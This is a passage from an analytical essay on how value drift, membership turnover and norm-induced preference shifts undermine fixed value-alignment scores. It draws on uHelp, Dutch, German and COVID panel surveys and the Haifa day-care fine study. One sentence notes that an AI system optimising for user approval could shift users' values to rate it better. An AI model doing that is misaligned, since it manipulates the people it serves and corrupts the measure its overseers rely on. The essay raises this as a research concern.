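Osman and d'Inverno's formula for p1 doesn't match their description of it. They describe fairness for the mothers as meaning that "one does not ask for help more than what they volunteer". But the formula requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, which is true when a member asks for more help than she offers. The formula for p2 has the same form.

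The satisfaction score follows the printed condition. R is the number of requests divided by the number of offers. When R is above 1, satisfaction is (R − 1) ÷ (max R − 1), where max R is a ceiling the designer picks. Otherwise, satisfaction is R − 1. With a ceiling of 10, a member who has asked ten times and offered twice has R = 5 and gets 0.44, while a member who has asked twice and offered ten times has R = 0.2 and gets −0.8. An app built on this formula would favour the greedy members whom the mothers wanted to keep out.

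This is surely a slip, and inverting the ratio fixes it. Even then, a member who gives exactly as much as she takes scores 0, and members who give more than they take score higher, which isn't quite what "balanced" suggests.

If a programmer found the slip after five years of use, correcting it would change every score, perhaps by more than any real change in the mothers' values. The taxonomy would record the correction as a new property node, just as it would record a change of mind. Because it has no place to record why a node was added, someone reading the history of the scores couldn't tell from the taxonomy whether the mothers had changed their values or a programmer had fixed a bug.

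### When to revise, and who decides

Osman and d'Inverno say that taxonomies evolve, though not often. Their notation has an index for context but not for time, though one could treat the mothers in year one and the mothers in year five as two contexts. The general taxonomy keeps p2 after everyone has stopped using it, so a program could score year-five behaviour by year-one fairness or the reverse, as the dated score A(s|t) requires. This wouldn't be possible with a single function f_v that the designer overwrites. Suppose the mothers held the worked example's weights at time 0 and their revised weights at time 1, while their behaviour stayed the same. Then A(1|0) is 0.475, A(1|1) is 0.515, and the whole rise of 0.04 belongs to the values part. Osman and d'Inverno don't take this step; in their example, the mothers' new importances replace the old ones.

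Dated importances would still miss changes inside a property node. For p3, satisfaction is 1 minus the ratio of the gap from an even distribution to the tolerance, as long as the gap is within the tolerance. A satisfaction of 0.9 therefore means that the gap is a tenth of the tolerance. If the volunteers halve the tolerance, the same gap gives a satisfaction of 0.8, and their score falls from 0.81 to 0.72, although the diagram and the importances have not changed.

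The examples also give no rule for when to revise the measure. In them, revision happens when a group has different needs or when members lose out under the current measure. The score doesn't show when revision is needed, because an app that blocks volunteers whom nobody chooses is doing exactly what p2 requires. The people who could report the problem are the blocked volunteers, and some of them will probably have stopped using the app.

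In Osman and d'Inverno's approach, the people affected discuss the abstract ideas and engineers write the properties. They leave to future work how a group agrees on its taxonomy, but mention that a company might set the values for an assistive robot, an elected board of medics might set them for a hospital, and uHelp's users might vote on theirs. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper from the same line of research, is stricter. Software agents may negotiate over norms, but only a human designer may change what a value means. This makes it clear who is responsible for the meaning, but a group's new idea of fairness has no effect until the designer hears of it and agrees to program it.

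A vote needs a rule for combining the answers, and changing that rule can change a group's values even if nobody changes their mind. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes a method that merges individual value systems by minimising their distance from a common one. A parameter p runs from 1, which the paper links to utilitarian ethics, to infinity, which it links to egalitarian ethics. For a single number, p = 1 gives the median and p = infinity gives the midpoint between the extremes. If three volunteers rate p3 at 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the group's importance for p3 is 0.9 with p = 1 and 0.45 with p = infinity, and the community's score drops from 0.81 to about 0.41. The paper computes several agreements, each for a different group, which would at least keep the dissenting volunteer's rating from being lost in a single combined value.

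### Asking people again

The most direct of several methods that could supply the revisions the taxonomy needs is to ask people what a value means to them in concrete cases. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes such a study with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. Osman's group is compiling patient cases, each with the patient's state, an action and the state afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. A search program then looks for the formulas that best reproduce their marks. The plan has one round, but if the hospital gave the same cases to the same doctors five years later, a difference between the formulas would be fairly good evidence that the doctors' understanding had changed.

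People also reveal values in how they explain their choices. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used a spring 2020 survey in which 1,376 people advised the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them wrote a reason for at least one choice. Sometimes the reason doesn't fit the choice, as when a person supports a subsidy for solar panels, which the analysts have linked to sustainability, but writes only about saving money. Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of estimating a person's priorities, some of which let the written reasons override the choices when the two conflicted. Accounting for these mismatches brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators. They also tried questioning first the participants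 whose choices and reasons disagreed most, which worked about as well as standard ways of picking whom to question.

Liscio and colleagues explain a mismatch as either a misreading by the language software or a real inconsistency in the person. The link between the policy and the value may also be out of date. If solar panels become cheap, many people who support the subsidy will be thinking of their bills, and a growing share of mismatches from one survey to the next would be an early sign of drift in the groundings. Liscio and colleagues don't use mismatches this way. They want policymakers to know people's values partly because value preferences tend to be stable over time.

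Learning values from behaviour requires the least effort from people, but its results are the hardest to interpret. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' study of Swiss train passengers, 388 people each made nine choices between two routes. The method found three groups: about 262 people who cared mainly about comfort, 88 who cared mainly about travel time, and 38 who cared mainly about cost. Business travellers made up 23 percent of the time group but 9 percent of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16 percent of the cost group but 8 percent of the sample. The groups may therefore partly reflect the trip a passenger was on. Someone who answered on a business trip one year and on a shopping trip the next might change groups even if their values stayed the same.

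Gaps in a grounding can also affect the weights. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted a single value system to all the passengers, comfort received a weight of 0.99. They suspect this happened because their definition of comfort didn't settle which route was more comfortable in 28 percent of the comparisons, so the software could rank those routes either way.

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* describes another problem for methods that learn from behaviour. An employee who values honesty withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. This is a short-term compromise, but software that updated on her behaviour would record her as now caring less about honesty.

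None of the learning methods from 2025 and 2026 discussed here tracks the same people's values over time. The closest is the method in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, which keeps collecting answers from its subjects while it learns and revises its groups, weights and groundings. The subjects are 15 simulated firefighters and 28 simulated cars whose values never change, so the revisions only bring the estimate closer to a fixed target. The method stores new answers with old ones and samples from them at random, so if a subject's values changed halfway through, it would fit a mixture of the old and new values. Discarding old answers would fix this but leave fewer answers to learn from.

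These methods include a measure that could detect a change in meaning. In their work on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite uHelp's two ideas of fairness as a case where their assumption of a shared grounding can fail. In their work on societies, they check the assumption by measuring coherence, the average share of people's judgements about a value that the shared grounding reproduces. Suppose two equally large groups judge the same pairs of outcomes and disagree about which is fairer in 40 percent of them. Any shared grounding contradicts one of the groups on each disputed pair, so coherence can't exceed 0.8. If a community's coherence on fairness fell from near 1 to 0.8 over five years, its members would have stopped meaning the same thing by the word. But if they all moved to a new meaning together, a newly learned grounding would again score near 1, and only testing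 the old grounding on the new judgements would show the change.

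## Surveys that follow the same people: how fast values change

The best defence of a measure with fixed values is that values change too slowly to matter. If the weights people give to equality and fairness hardly change while a norm is in force, the old and new standards give nearly the same score, and A(1|0) can be used in place of A(1|1). Psychologists who think that values settle before adulthood would expect the weights to change this little.

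Panel surveys can test the claim because they ask the same people the same questions at intervals. If two separate samples taken ten years apart differ, we can't tell whether people changed or the samples just included different people.

### Australians before and during the pandemic

COVID-19 disrupted almost everyone's life at once, which makes it a severe test of how stable values are. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of Australian adults that already had measurements from 2017, 2018 and 2019. 2,321 people answered in April 2020, and 1,442 did in November and December 2020. They completed the Schwartz Values Best–Worst Survey, picking the most and least important values from short lists. One value's score can therefore rise only if others fall, as with weights that must add up to 100 percent.

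All four broad groups of values were stable before the pandemic. Then three of them moved:

| Group of values | April 2020 | November–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation (security, tradition, conformity) | Rose | Still above the old level |
| Openness to change (independence, excitement, pleasure) | Fell | Recovered overall |
| Self-transcendence (care for other people and nature) | No change | Fell |
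| Self-enhancement (success, power) | No change | No change |

The values of people who worried more about the virus changed more. Although openness recovered overall, pleasure and enjoyment stayed less important while independence and intellectual pursuits became more important, according to the researchers' account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Openness had already been losing importance before the pandemic, which sped up the fall, according to the University of Western Australia's *Personal values found to backflip during COVID-19* (2021).

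This is a problem for the defence. Someone who looked at the first three surveys would have correctly concluded that these people's values were stable, and would have had no warning of the change that followed.

Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, measured the size of such shifts in a smaller panel of 215 Polish adults. The participants answered on a scale from 1 to 6 nine months before the first lockdown, then two and four weeks into it. The importance of following rules rose from 4.38 to 4.55 and was then 4.53. Hedonism fell from 4.21 to 4.09 and then 4.04. Each of these changes was a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. The largest shift, in the importance of thinking for oneself, was a bit less than 0.3 standard deviations. Of the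 19 values in the questionnaire, 11 moved, but two weeks later five of those were no longer clearly different from their old level.

The direction is harder to predict than the size. Poles gave more importance to tolerance and nature in the first weeks, while Australians cared less about other people and nature by the end of the year. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, Vecchione (2022) expected conservation to rise between July 2020, when the virus had retreated, and the second wave that November. Neither conservation nor any other group average changed among his 187 participants. Individuals did change, but in different directions. The 44 people whose finances had worsened since before the pandemic gained more in conservation than the rest. Vecchione had no measurement from before the pandemic, so his participants' largest changes may have come before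 his first survey.

### Rank order and averages

Psychologists use "stable" in two senses, and a measure of alignment needs both. Rank-order stability means that people keep their places relative to one another, so whoever cared most about fairness in the first survey still does in the second. Researchers measure it as a correlation between the two surveys, where 1 means the order is the same and 0 means the first order doesn't help predict the second. Mean-level change is the change in the group's average.

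In this invented example, five people divide 100 points between equality and fairness. The table shows their points for fairness in a first survey and in two possible outcomes of a second.

| Person | First survey | Second survey, everyone shifts | Second survey, people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Cem | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Dora | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Eva | 50 | 70 | 40 |
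| Average | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Rank-order correlation with first survey | – | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If everyone's score for fairness rises by 20 points, the correlation between surveys is perfect, because it depends only on people's order, which hasn't changed. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would call these values completely stable, though fairness has gone from the less important value to an equally important one. If people trade places instead, the group's average stays at 30, so a measure based on it would miss that all five have changed.

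Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed the values of 1,599 Dutch people seven times from 2008 to 2020. The average rank-order correlation was 0.53 between one survey and the next and 0.44 between the first and the last. The 0.44 probably makes the change look larger than it was, because the correlation was already 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and it seems unlikely that people's values change that much in a year. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is probably noise, such as a passing mood or a question read differently (two of the nine values were measured with a single question). If 0.53 is about the highest correlation this questionnaire can show, then 0.44 is 83 percent of the maximum after twelve years, which is slow change.

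The averages changed mostly in the youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992. Their rating of an exciting life fell by about 0.05 points a year, or a little over half a point in all. By 2020 they rated it lower than the previous generation had in 2008. Security became more important to them, while achievement, conformity and hedonism didn't change in any generation.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in two German panels, lasting 18 and 26 years, that people's values keep changing until about age 40. The shorter panel followed 242 people with ties to the peace movement, who were 28 on average when it began. Their rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and then returned to its starting level of 4.76, so a study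 that stopped after ten years would have recorded a decline.

### Changes that last and changes that don't

Someone who gives a different answer two years later may have changed their mind or may have had a bad day. A third survey helps to tell which. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey in the United States, which between 2006 and 2014 questioned three sets of adults three times each, two years apart. They compared two accounts of how people answer. On the "settled dispositions" account, each adult has a fixed tendency, and every answer is that tendency plus some temporary influence. On the "active updating" account, each answer starts from the last one, so a change carries forward. They combined the two in one equation:

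expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the second answer's share of that predictive weight. If people's dispositions are settled, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If people update their views, the first answer adds less once the second is known, and φ moves towards 1.

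Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 attitudes and behaviours. For most of them, φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 they found no evidence of updating. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first survey and the second. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have kept the new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people show evidence of lasting change. This estimate is low, because nearly everyone who really changes their mind should keep the new answer. If 37 people really changed their minds and half of the other 220 also kept the new answer, the total would be 147. Even so, 37 people are less than 2 percent of the sample.

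The exceptions include all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating during years when many political leaders publicly changed their position. On several other questions, such as whether people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under updated.

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that if everyone moves in the same direction, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ does not change. Their test would therefore make the invented group, in which everyone shifted by 20 points, look completely settled, and it could miss much of the Australian turn towards security. Their results are good evidence that adults rarely permanently change their order relative to one another, but much weaker evidence that averages stay the same.

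The same question can also refer to different things at different times. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of all, but only in the panel during which the presidency changed hands, so people were answering the same question about a different administration. Questions about values can instead miss a change. The Dutch panel asks people how important "equality" is, and someone who used to think of income and now thinks of wealth may give the same rating both times. We can therefore use panels of this kind to test whether weights are stable, but we can learn very little from them about groundings.

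Researchers have since turned from whether people change to how much. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, point out that earlier methods, including Vaisey's own, can't distinguish a small change in many people from a large change in a few. The difference matters for norms, since a large change in a few people may leave the average the same but put a norm at odds with those few. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, think the disagreement persists because researchers have been testing models against each other. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, still treats the contribution of individual change as an open question. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) describes both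 values and social attitudes as fairly stable but gradually evolving. I expect that description to hold, at least in decades without major upheaval.

### New generations and new members

A group's average values can also change through turnover in its members, which the five types of value change leave out. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people acquire their values in their formative years and stay fairly stable as adults, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Smallenbroek and colleagues reject the claim that adults are stable, but generations replace each other either way. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that American opinion on legalising marijuana has changed mainly through this replacement, while many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage.

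In the Dutch panel, no generation changed its rating of hedonism in twelve years, but the generations differed a great deal. On a scale centred on each person's own average rating, people born between 1925 and 1945 averaged 0.08 in 2008, and those born between 1980 and 1992 averaged 0.60. The whole sample averaged 0.28. If newcomers with the youngest generation's ratings replaced the 285 oldest members, the sample's average would rise to 0.37 without any generation changing its rating.

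Leijen and colleagues couldn't observe this directly because their sample includes only people who answered all seven times. Only 24 percent of the 6,700 people who answered in 2008 did so, and their average age was 50, compared with 46 for the full group. The sample therefore underrepresents young people, whose values change most, and probably understates how much Dutch values changed.

### How large a change reverses a ranking

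Suppose, again with invented numbers, that norm P scores 0.60 on equality and 0.20 on fairness, and norm Q scores 0.45 on both. If fairness has weight w and equality has weight 1 − w, P's total is 0.60 × (1 − w) + 0.20 × w, and Q's is always 0.45. At the five people's first average, w = 0.30, P scores higher, 0.48 to 0.45. The two tie at w = 0.375, and at w = 0.50, after everyone has shifted, Q scores higher, 0.45 to 0.40.

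The change in weight that it takes to reverse a ranking is

(leader's present lead) ÷ (leader's advantage on one value + rival's advantage on the other)

which here is 0.03 ÷ (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Norms that are close in total but very different in character need the smallest push.

Survey ratings aren't weights, but treating the weights of two values as proportional to their average ratings gives a crude sense of scale. In the Polish panel, following rules then rises from 51.0 to 52.9 percent of its combined weight with hedonism, a shift of 1.9 points (2.4 if ratings are measured from the bottom of the scale, which is 1). Among the German peace activists, conservation rises from 49.5 to 52.0 percent of its combined weight with openness to change, a shift of 2.5 points in 18 years. The scales and the people differ, so the comparison is loose, but values seem to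 have shifted about as much in the first month of a pandemic as in 18 years of growing older.

Neither shift would reverse the order of P and Q. In Montes and Sierra's tax society, the product norms overtake the norms that were best for equality when fairness reaches about 17 percent of the weight. A society that gives fairness 5 percent is 12 points short of that, while one that gives it 15 percent is only 2 points short, a gap that a shift the size of Poland's could close.

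Such a reversal causes only a small loss, though. When the weight moves past the tie, the loss from keeping the old norm is the distance past the tie multiplied by the same sum of advantages. For the tax society that sum is 1.40, so a shift of 2.5 points causes a loss of at most 0.035 on a scale from −1 to 1. The strongest defence of fixed values is that shifts of the size found in these panels can only reverse the order of nearly tied norms, and it doesn't matter much which of those a designer picks.

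The argument depends on the group keeping roughly the same members. Suppose the group choosing between P and Q gives fairness an average weight of 30 percent. If the people who leave are typical of the group and those who join give fairness 60 percent, the average passes 37.5 percent and Q overtakes P once newcomers make up more than a quarter of the group. That much turnover takes decades in a country, but an app like uHelp could replace a quarter of its members in a year. A panel of the members who stayed would show stable values, so an operator who wants the group's current weights also has to ask the people who joined last month.

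## Late fees at day-care centres: a norm that changes the values it is judged by

Ageing, a pandemic and new members change a group's values whatever norm is in force. A norm can also change the values by which people judge it. An induced preference shift is a change in values caused by the norm or AI system being evaluated. The best-known possible example comes from Haifa, Israel, where *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested whether a fine would make parents collect their children from day care on time.

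### Ten centres, twenty weeks

The ten private centres closed at four in the afternoon. The parents' contract gave the opening hours but no penalty for lateness, and when a parent was late, a teacher stayed with the child as part of the job. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The fine was about $2.70, compared with a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels and a babysitter's wage of 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres never had a fine. In the seventeenth week the six centres withdrew theirs without giving a reason.

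| Weeks | Late pick-ups per week, average of the six fined centres | Average of the four other centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, no fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in the six centres | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in the six centres | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, fine withdrawn | 18.7 | 8.3 |

At the fined centres, which had about 34 children each, the share of late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 percent to 11 percent and stayed there after the fine ended.

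Not every group of parents reacted this way. In a draft of the same paper, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) listed a seventh fined centre, where late pick-ups averaged 6.25 a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. The published table omits this centre, and the researchers explain in a footnote that they left out two centres with incomplete records. Including it would put the average at about 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine and 15 during it, instead of 8 and 16, so the main result doesn't depend on this centre.

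### An obligation that became a purchase, or a threat that turned out to be mild

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations, and they differ on whether anybody's values changed.

According to the purchase explanation, parents at first saw the waiting teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't exploit. The fine put a price on the waiting, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they want. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended in week 17. Gneezy and Rustichini explain that with a further rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that needing three social norms to explain three facts is not ideal. If lateness was a purchase, making it free should also have increased it, but it hardly changed, perhaps because the 10-shekel fine had deterred very few parents.

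The information explanation assumes that parents are selfish and that their preferences never change. Parents don't know whether the owner of their centre is severe and might exclude a child, or is mild and can at most charge a small fine. While they are unsure, they limit their lateness to avoid provoking her. When she introduces a fine, they conclude that she is mild. Being late is worth more to them than 10 shekels, so they come late whenever they like. They still believe she is mild after she withdraws the fine, which explains, without any extra assumption, why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks.

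Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they can't refute either account. To support the purchase explanation, they cite another of their experiments, in which people answered IQ test questions. Participants who were promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were told nothing about payment per answer. Mentioning a tiny sum seems to have changed how people saw the task, though answering test questions is quite different from picking up a child late.

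In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues later described the day-care situation to online participants and asked how they would behave. In their initial results, fines reduced the lateness participants expected of themselves but did not change how they judged it morally. This is some evidence against the purchase explanation, but the participants only imagined a fine, and lateness may stop feeling wrong only after a parent has paid for a few weeks.

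*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found the opposite result with real parents in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents in all 32 of its after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had included parents in the working group that designed the fine, justified it by the burden on staff, and scaled it to the length of the delay and the parents' income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin think this design preserved the parents' sense of obligation and may have strengthened it. But the information explanation also predicts the fall, because parents who know that exclusion is possible have no reason to conclude that a fine is the worst that can happen. Lateness was also much rarer to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pick-ups, and because every centre adopted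 the fine, there were no unfined centres for comparison.

### Scoring the fine

Suppose the parents care about treating the teachers fairly. The scales in this example are invented, but the counts are from Haifa. Before the fine, parents regard each late pick-up as an imposition, so they ground fairness in 1 − L/10, where L is the number of late pick-ups per centre per week. No late pick-ups scores 1, and 20 scores −1. If the purchase explanation is right, parents later come to think that they treat the teachers fairly as long as they pay whatever the centre charges, even if it charges nothing. The new grounding is twice the share of late pick-ups paid for at the price charged, minus 1. If everybody pays, this is 1 in every period.

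| Period | Late pick-ups | Score by the values held before the fine | Score by the values held after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0: before the fine | 8.0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Time 1: fine in force, weeks 9–16 | 18.5 | −0.85 | 1 |
| Time 2: fine withdrawn | 18.7 | −0.87 | 1 |

The score rises from A(0|0) = 0.20 to A(1|1) = 1, with a behaviour part of −1.05 and a values part of +1.85. An owner who regularly asked parents what they considered fair, and updated her measure to match, would record the fine as a great success because it had lowered the standard. If she calculated the change in standard first and the change in behaviour second, the values part would be 0.80 and the behaviour part zero, so the behaviour part would not show that lateness had doubled. When a norm may have altered the values, it is therefore much safer to calculate the behaviour part by the old standard.

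If the information explanation is right, the parents still think that lateness is an imposition. A(1|1) is then −0.85, the same as A(1|0), and the whole fall of 1.05 comes from the change in behaviour. The same attendance records are compatible with scores of 1 and −0.85. To choose between the scores, researchers would have had to ask the parents what they thought they owed the teachers.

Both versions count only the parents' views, although the teachers were the ones who waited and the fines went to the owner. If the teachers kept the old idea of fairness and their view counted as much as the parents', A(1|1) on the purchase explanation would be about 0.08 instead of 1.

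The centres had the same norm in the first four weeks and the last four, with no fine in force, but there were more than twice as many late pick-ups in the last four. A model in which behaviour depends only on the norm and a constant value system has to predict the same number for both periods, so it can't describe the parents in both. Something else must vary, either the parents' grounding of fairness or their beliefs about the owner. A designer could write the history into a constant rule, such as "lateness is an imposition unless the centre has ever charged for it", but only after seeing what the fine did.

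### Why a search would recommend the fine

A program could search for the best late-fee policy the way Montes and Sierra's program searched for the best taxes. In its model, a parent comes late if the extra time is worth more than the fine plus the guilt, with guilt set at 30 shekels. Suppose the extra time is worth more than 40 shekels in 3 of every 100 pick-ups, more than 30 in 5 and more than 10 in 11. Without a fine, 5 pick-ups are late. Holding guilt constant, the program predicts that a 10-shekel fine will cut this to 3, and recommends the fine. But if the fine removes the guilt, 11 pick-ups are late, which is about what happened in Haifa.

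In the tax society, a designer could respond to a change of priorities by running the search again. At the day-care centres, a second search can't restore the original arrangement, in which there were 5 late pick-ups without a fine. Once the guilt has gone, abolishing the fine leaves at least 11 late pick-ups, and the program would have to set the fine at 30 shekels to get back to 5.

Grading each policy by the values it leaves people with would be worse, because the search would then favour policies under which parents stop minding lateness. An AI system that learned from its users' approval could go wrong in the same way.

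### Institutions that shape preferences

Before the Haifa day-care study, economists had long treated preferences as given. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) argued that markets and other economic institutions shape what people value, and that if a policy affects preferences, nobody can accurately predict or coherently evaluate its consequences while ignoring that effect. He wrote that institutions change how people see a situation, as a market-like setting does, and affect whether people act for a reward or for the activity itself. Institutions also affect which norms benefit people in their dealings with one another, shape character through the tasks they set, and influence how children learn values at home and at school.

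Bowles counts a change in behaviour as a change of preferences only if the new preference also explains what people do in situations other than the one that produced it. He cites an experiment by Breer and Locke in which less than four hours of working on assigned tasks changed people's attitudes on apparently unrelated matters. The Haifa study meets this criterion only in part. Parents kept coming late after the fine was removed, but at the same centres and to the same teachers, and nobody checked whether they had also become less considerate towards, for example, a neighbour who minded their child. Bowles admits that little of the evidence for his five effects would convince a determined sceptic.

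Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments on the narrower question of what fines and payments do to moral motives. Standard economics assumes that the two simply add up, an assumption they call separability. When an incentive weakens people's moral motives, it crowds them out, and when it strengthens them, it crowds them in. Their model gives the strength of the moral motive under an incentive of size s as

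λ₀ × (1 + λc + λm × s)

where λ₀ is the strength of the motive without any incentive, λc is the effect of there being an incentive at all, and λm is the effect of each unit of it. If λc and λm are both zero, separability holds.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated these effects from an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, in which 192 German students contributed to a common project. Without a bonus, selfish players would have contributed 25 units, but the students contributed about 37, so about 12 units came from moral motives. By Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's estimate, a bonus close to zero would have reduced contributions to about 34.5, a loss of 21 percent of the moral part. Each further unit of bonus then raised contributions by 0.31, less than the 0.42 expected under separability. A large bonus still raised contributions from 37 units to 53, so an observer who compared only these two numbers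 would miss the crowding out.

In the late-fee example, the parents' initial guilt, λ₀, is equivalent to 30 shekels and the fine is 10. The fine reduces lateness only if it removes less than a third of the guilt, because otherwise the lost guilt is worth at least as much as the fine. A fine above 30 shekels reduces lateness even if it removes all the guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini also expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

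Crowding out was more common than crowding in, which appeared in about 31 percent of the surveyed experiments. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes trace crowding out to four mechanisms, several of which may operate in the same experiment: the incentive leads people to see the setting as one for self-interest (49 percent of experiments), reveals something unfavourable about whoever set it (29 percent), threatens their sense of autonomy (25 percent), or changes what they learn to value (18 percent). These shares are a poor guide to how common crowding out is in ordinary economic life, because almost all the experiments concerned sharing and cooperation, where people have a moral motive to lose. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2017), an essay on Bowles's later work, the economist Rachel Kranton judged that the mechanism "remains largely hidden" and depends on local understandings of money.

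The cases of crowding in have something in common with Asnières. Cardenas had Colombian villagers play a game about harvesting a shared resource. Without a fine they took 44 percent less than a selfish player would, and with a small fine 55 percent less. Raising the fine had almost no further effect, so the fine seems to have worked as a reminder that the resource was shared. Tyran and Feld found that a mild penalty made little difference to Swiss students' contributions when the experimenters imposed it, but that students complied much better when they had voted for it. This is a problem for the formulas, which treat a norm only as a change in what actions lead to. In Sierra and colleagues' model, a 10-shekel fine that parents drew up themselves is the same norm as one that appeared on the noticeboard, but the two may lead to very different values.

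Some crowding out lasts only as long as the incentive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate this with a visitor who eats pasta in Italy. If the visitor goes back to potatoes at home, the taste depended on the situation. If not, the visitor's preference has changed. By this test, they list Haifa among the experiments consistent with lasting change, but they also mark it as consistent with the other mechanisms.

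They describe a model of change over years in which people tend to adopt the values they believe to be common. Suppose 60 percent of a population helps others out of concern for them, and then a subsidy for helping is introduced. Observers can now attribute the help to the money. If this leads them to discount the number of sincere helpers by a quarter, they see 45 percent instead of 60. Concern for others now looks like a minority value, so conformity works against it. The subsidy still makes helping more rewarding, so the net effect depends on which force is stronger. No experiment in the survey could test this mechanism, because the longest laboratory sessions last a few hours and such values take years to spread.

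### Values as the fixed point

Some researchers who simulate societies to advise policymakers make the opposite modelling choice and treat values as stable. In their simulations, agents move between groups, circumstances change, and social norms appear, adapt and die out. The researchers keep values stable because a modeller could explain any outcome after the fact if preferences and norms both shifted freely. Members of a group share values, and a norm changes when it no longer serves those values in the new situation.

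This fits much of what happened at the Haifa day-care centres. In Gneezy and Rustichini's own purchase explanation, social norms stay constant, including the norm that people should accept favours with restraint. The fine changes whether a parent counts the teacher's waiting as a favour. One can say that the parents valued consideration for others throughout, but that the fine led them to stop applying that value to late pick-ups.

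This description explains the parents' behaviour well, and it agrees with the panel surveys in which the importance of broad values changed slowly. A fixed score still fails, because the grounding changed. A modeller who calls consideration stable and an analyst who reports that its measure changed from 1 − L/10 to the share of pick-ups paid for are describing the same parents, but only the analyst has to decide which number to publish.

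The stable-values approach has trouble with the long-run part of Bowles's argument, in which institutions affect what children learn to care about. Treating values as constant is reasonable in a simulation of a few years, but in one that covers a generation, it rules out this effect by assumption.

### Value-norm equilibrium

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) want to model how norms and values influence each other. They study sociotechnical systems, in which people and organisations act together with software agents that represent them. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that members can follow the rules and act on their own values at the same time. A vaccination requirement that stays in force after the pandemic ends is an example of disequilibrium. The researchers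 accept that a state near equilibrium is good enough, and that some disobedience may be desirable.

Two processes move the system towards equilibrium. In norm revision, the organisation changes its rules. In value reflection, a member reconsiders how much each value matters, or notices a value they hadn't been aware of. The proposed software agents would each have a module that detects repeated conflicts between values and rules and, when necessary, consults the person the agent represents.

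To determine when either process is due, Ajmeri and colleagues propose misalignment indices for single members, for groups and for the whole system. Temporal indices would show whether misalignment is growing, oscillating or stable. They give no formula, but the series A(0|0), A(1|1), A(2|2) would be a natural candidate. On the purchase explanation, this series for Haifa is 0.20, 1, 1, which looks like a system settling into equilibrium. Judged throughout by the parents' original values, the series is 0.20, −0.85, −0.87. An index of current agreement therefore needs to be reported together with agreement judged by the original values.

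They also distinguish two tipping points. At the first, values have shifted enough to trigger a change in the norm, for instance because members no longer trust the organisation to protect something they care about and stop complying. At the second, a norm produces a lasting change in values, for instance because people adopt it quickly and make it their own. An organisation that knew how close it was to each point could decide when to change a rule and when to resist pressure to change it.

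If the purchase explanation is right, the Haifa centres crossed the second tipping point within about a month. Lateness in the six centres showed no trend in the month before (weeks 1 to 4), and nobody could have estimated the threshold from those counts. Estimating it would take experiments with different fines on comparable parents, and each experiment might permanently change the parents who took part.

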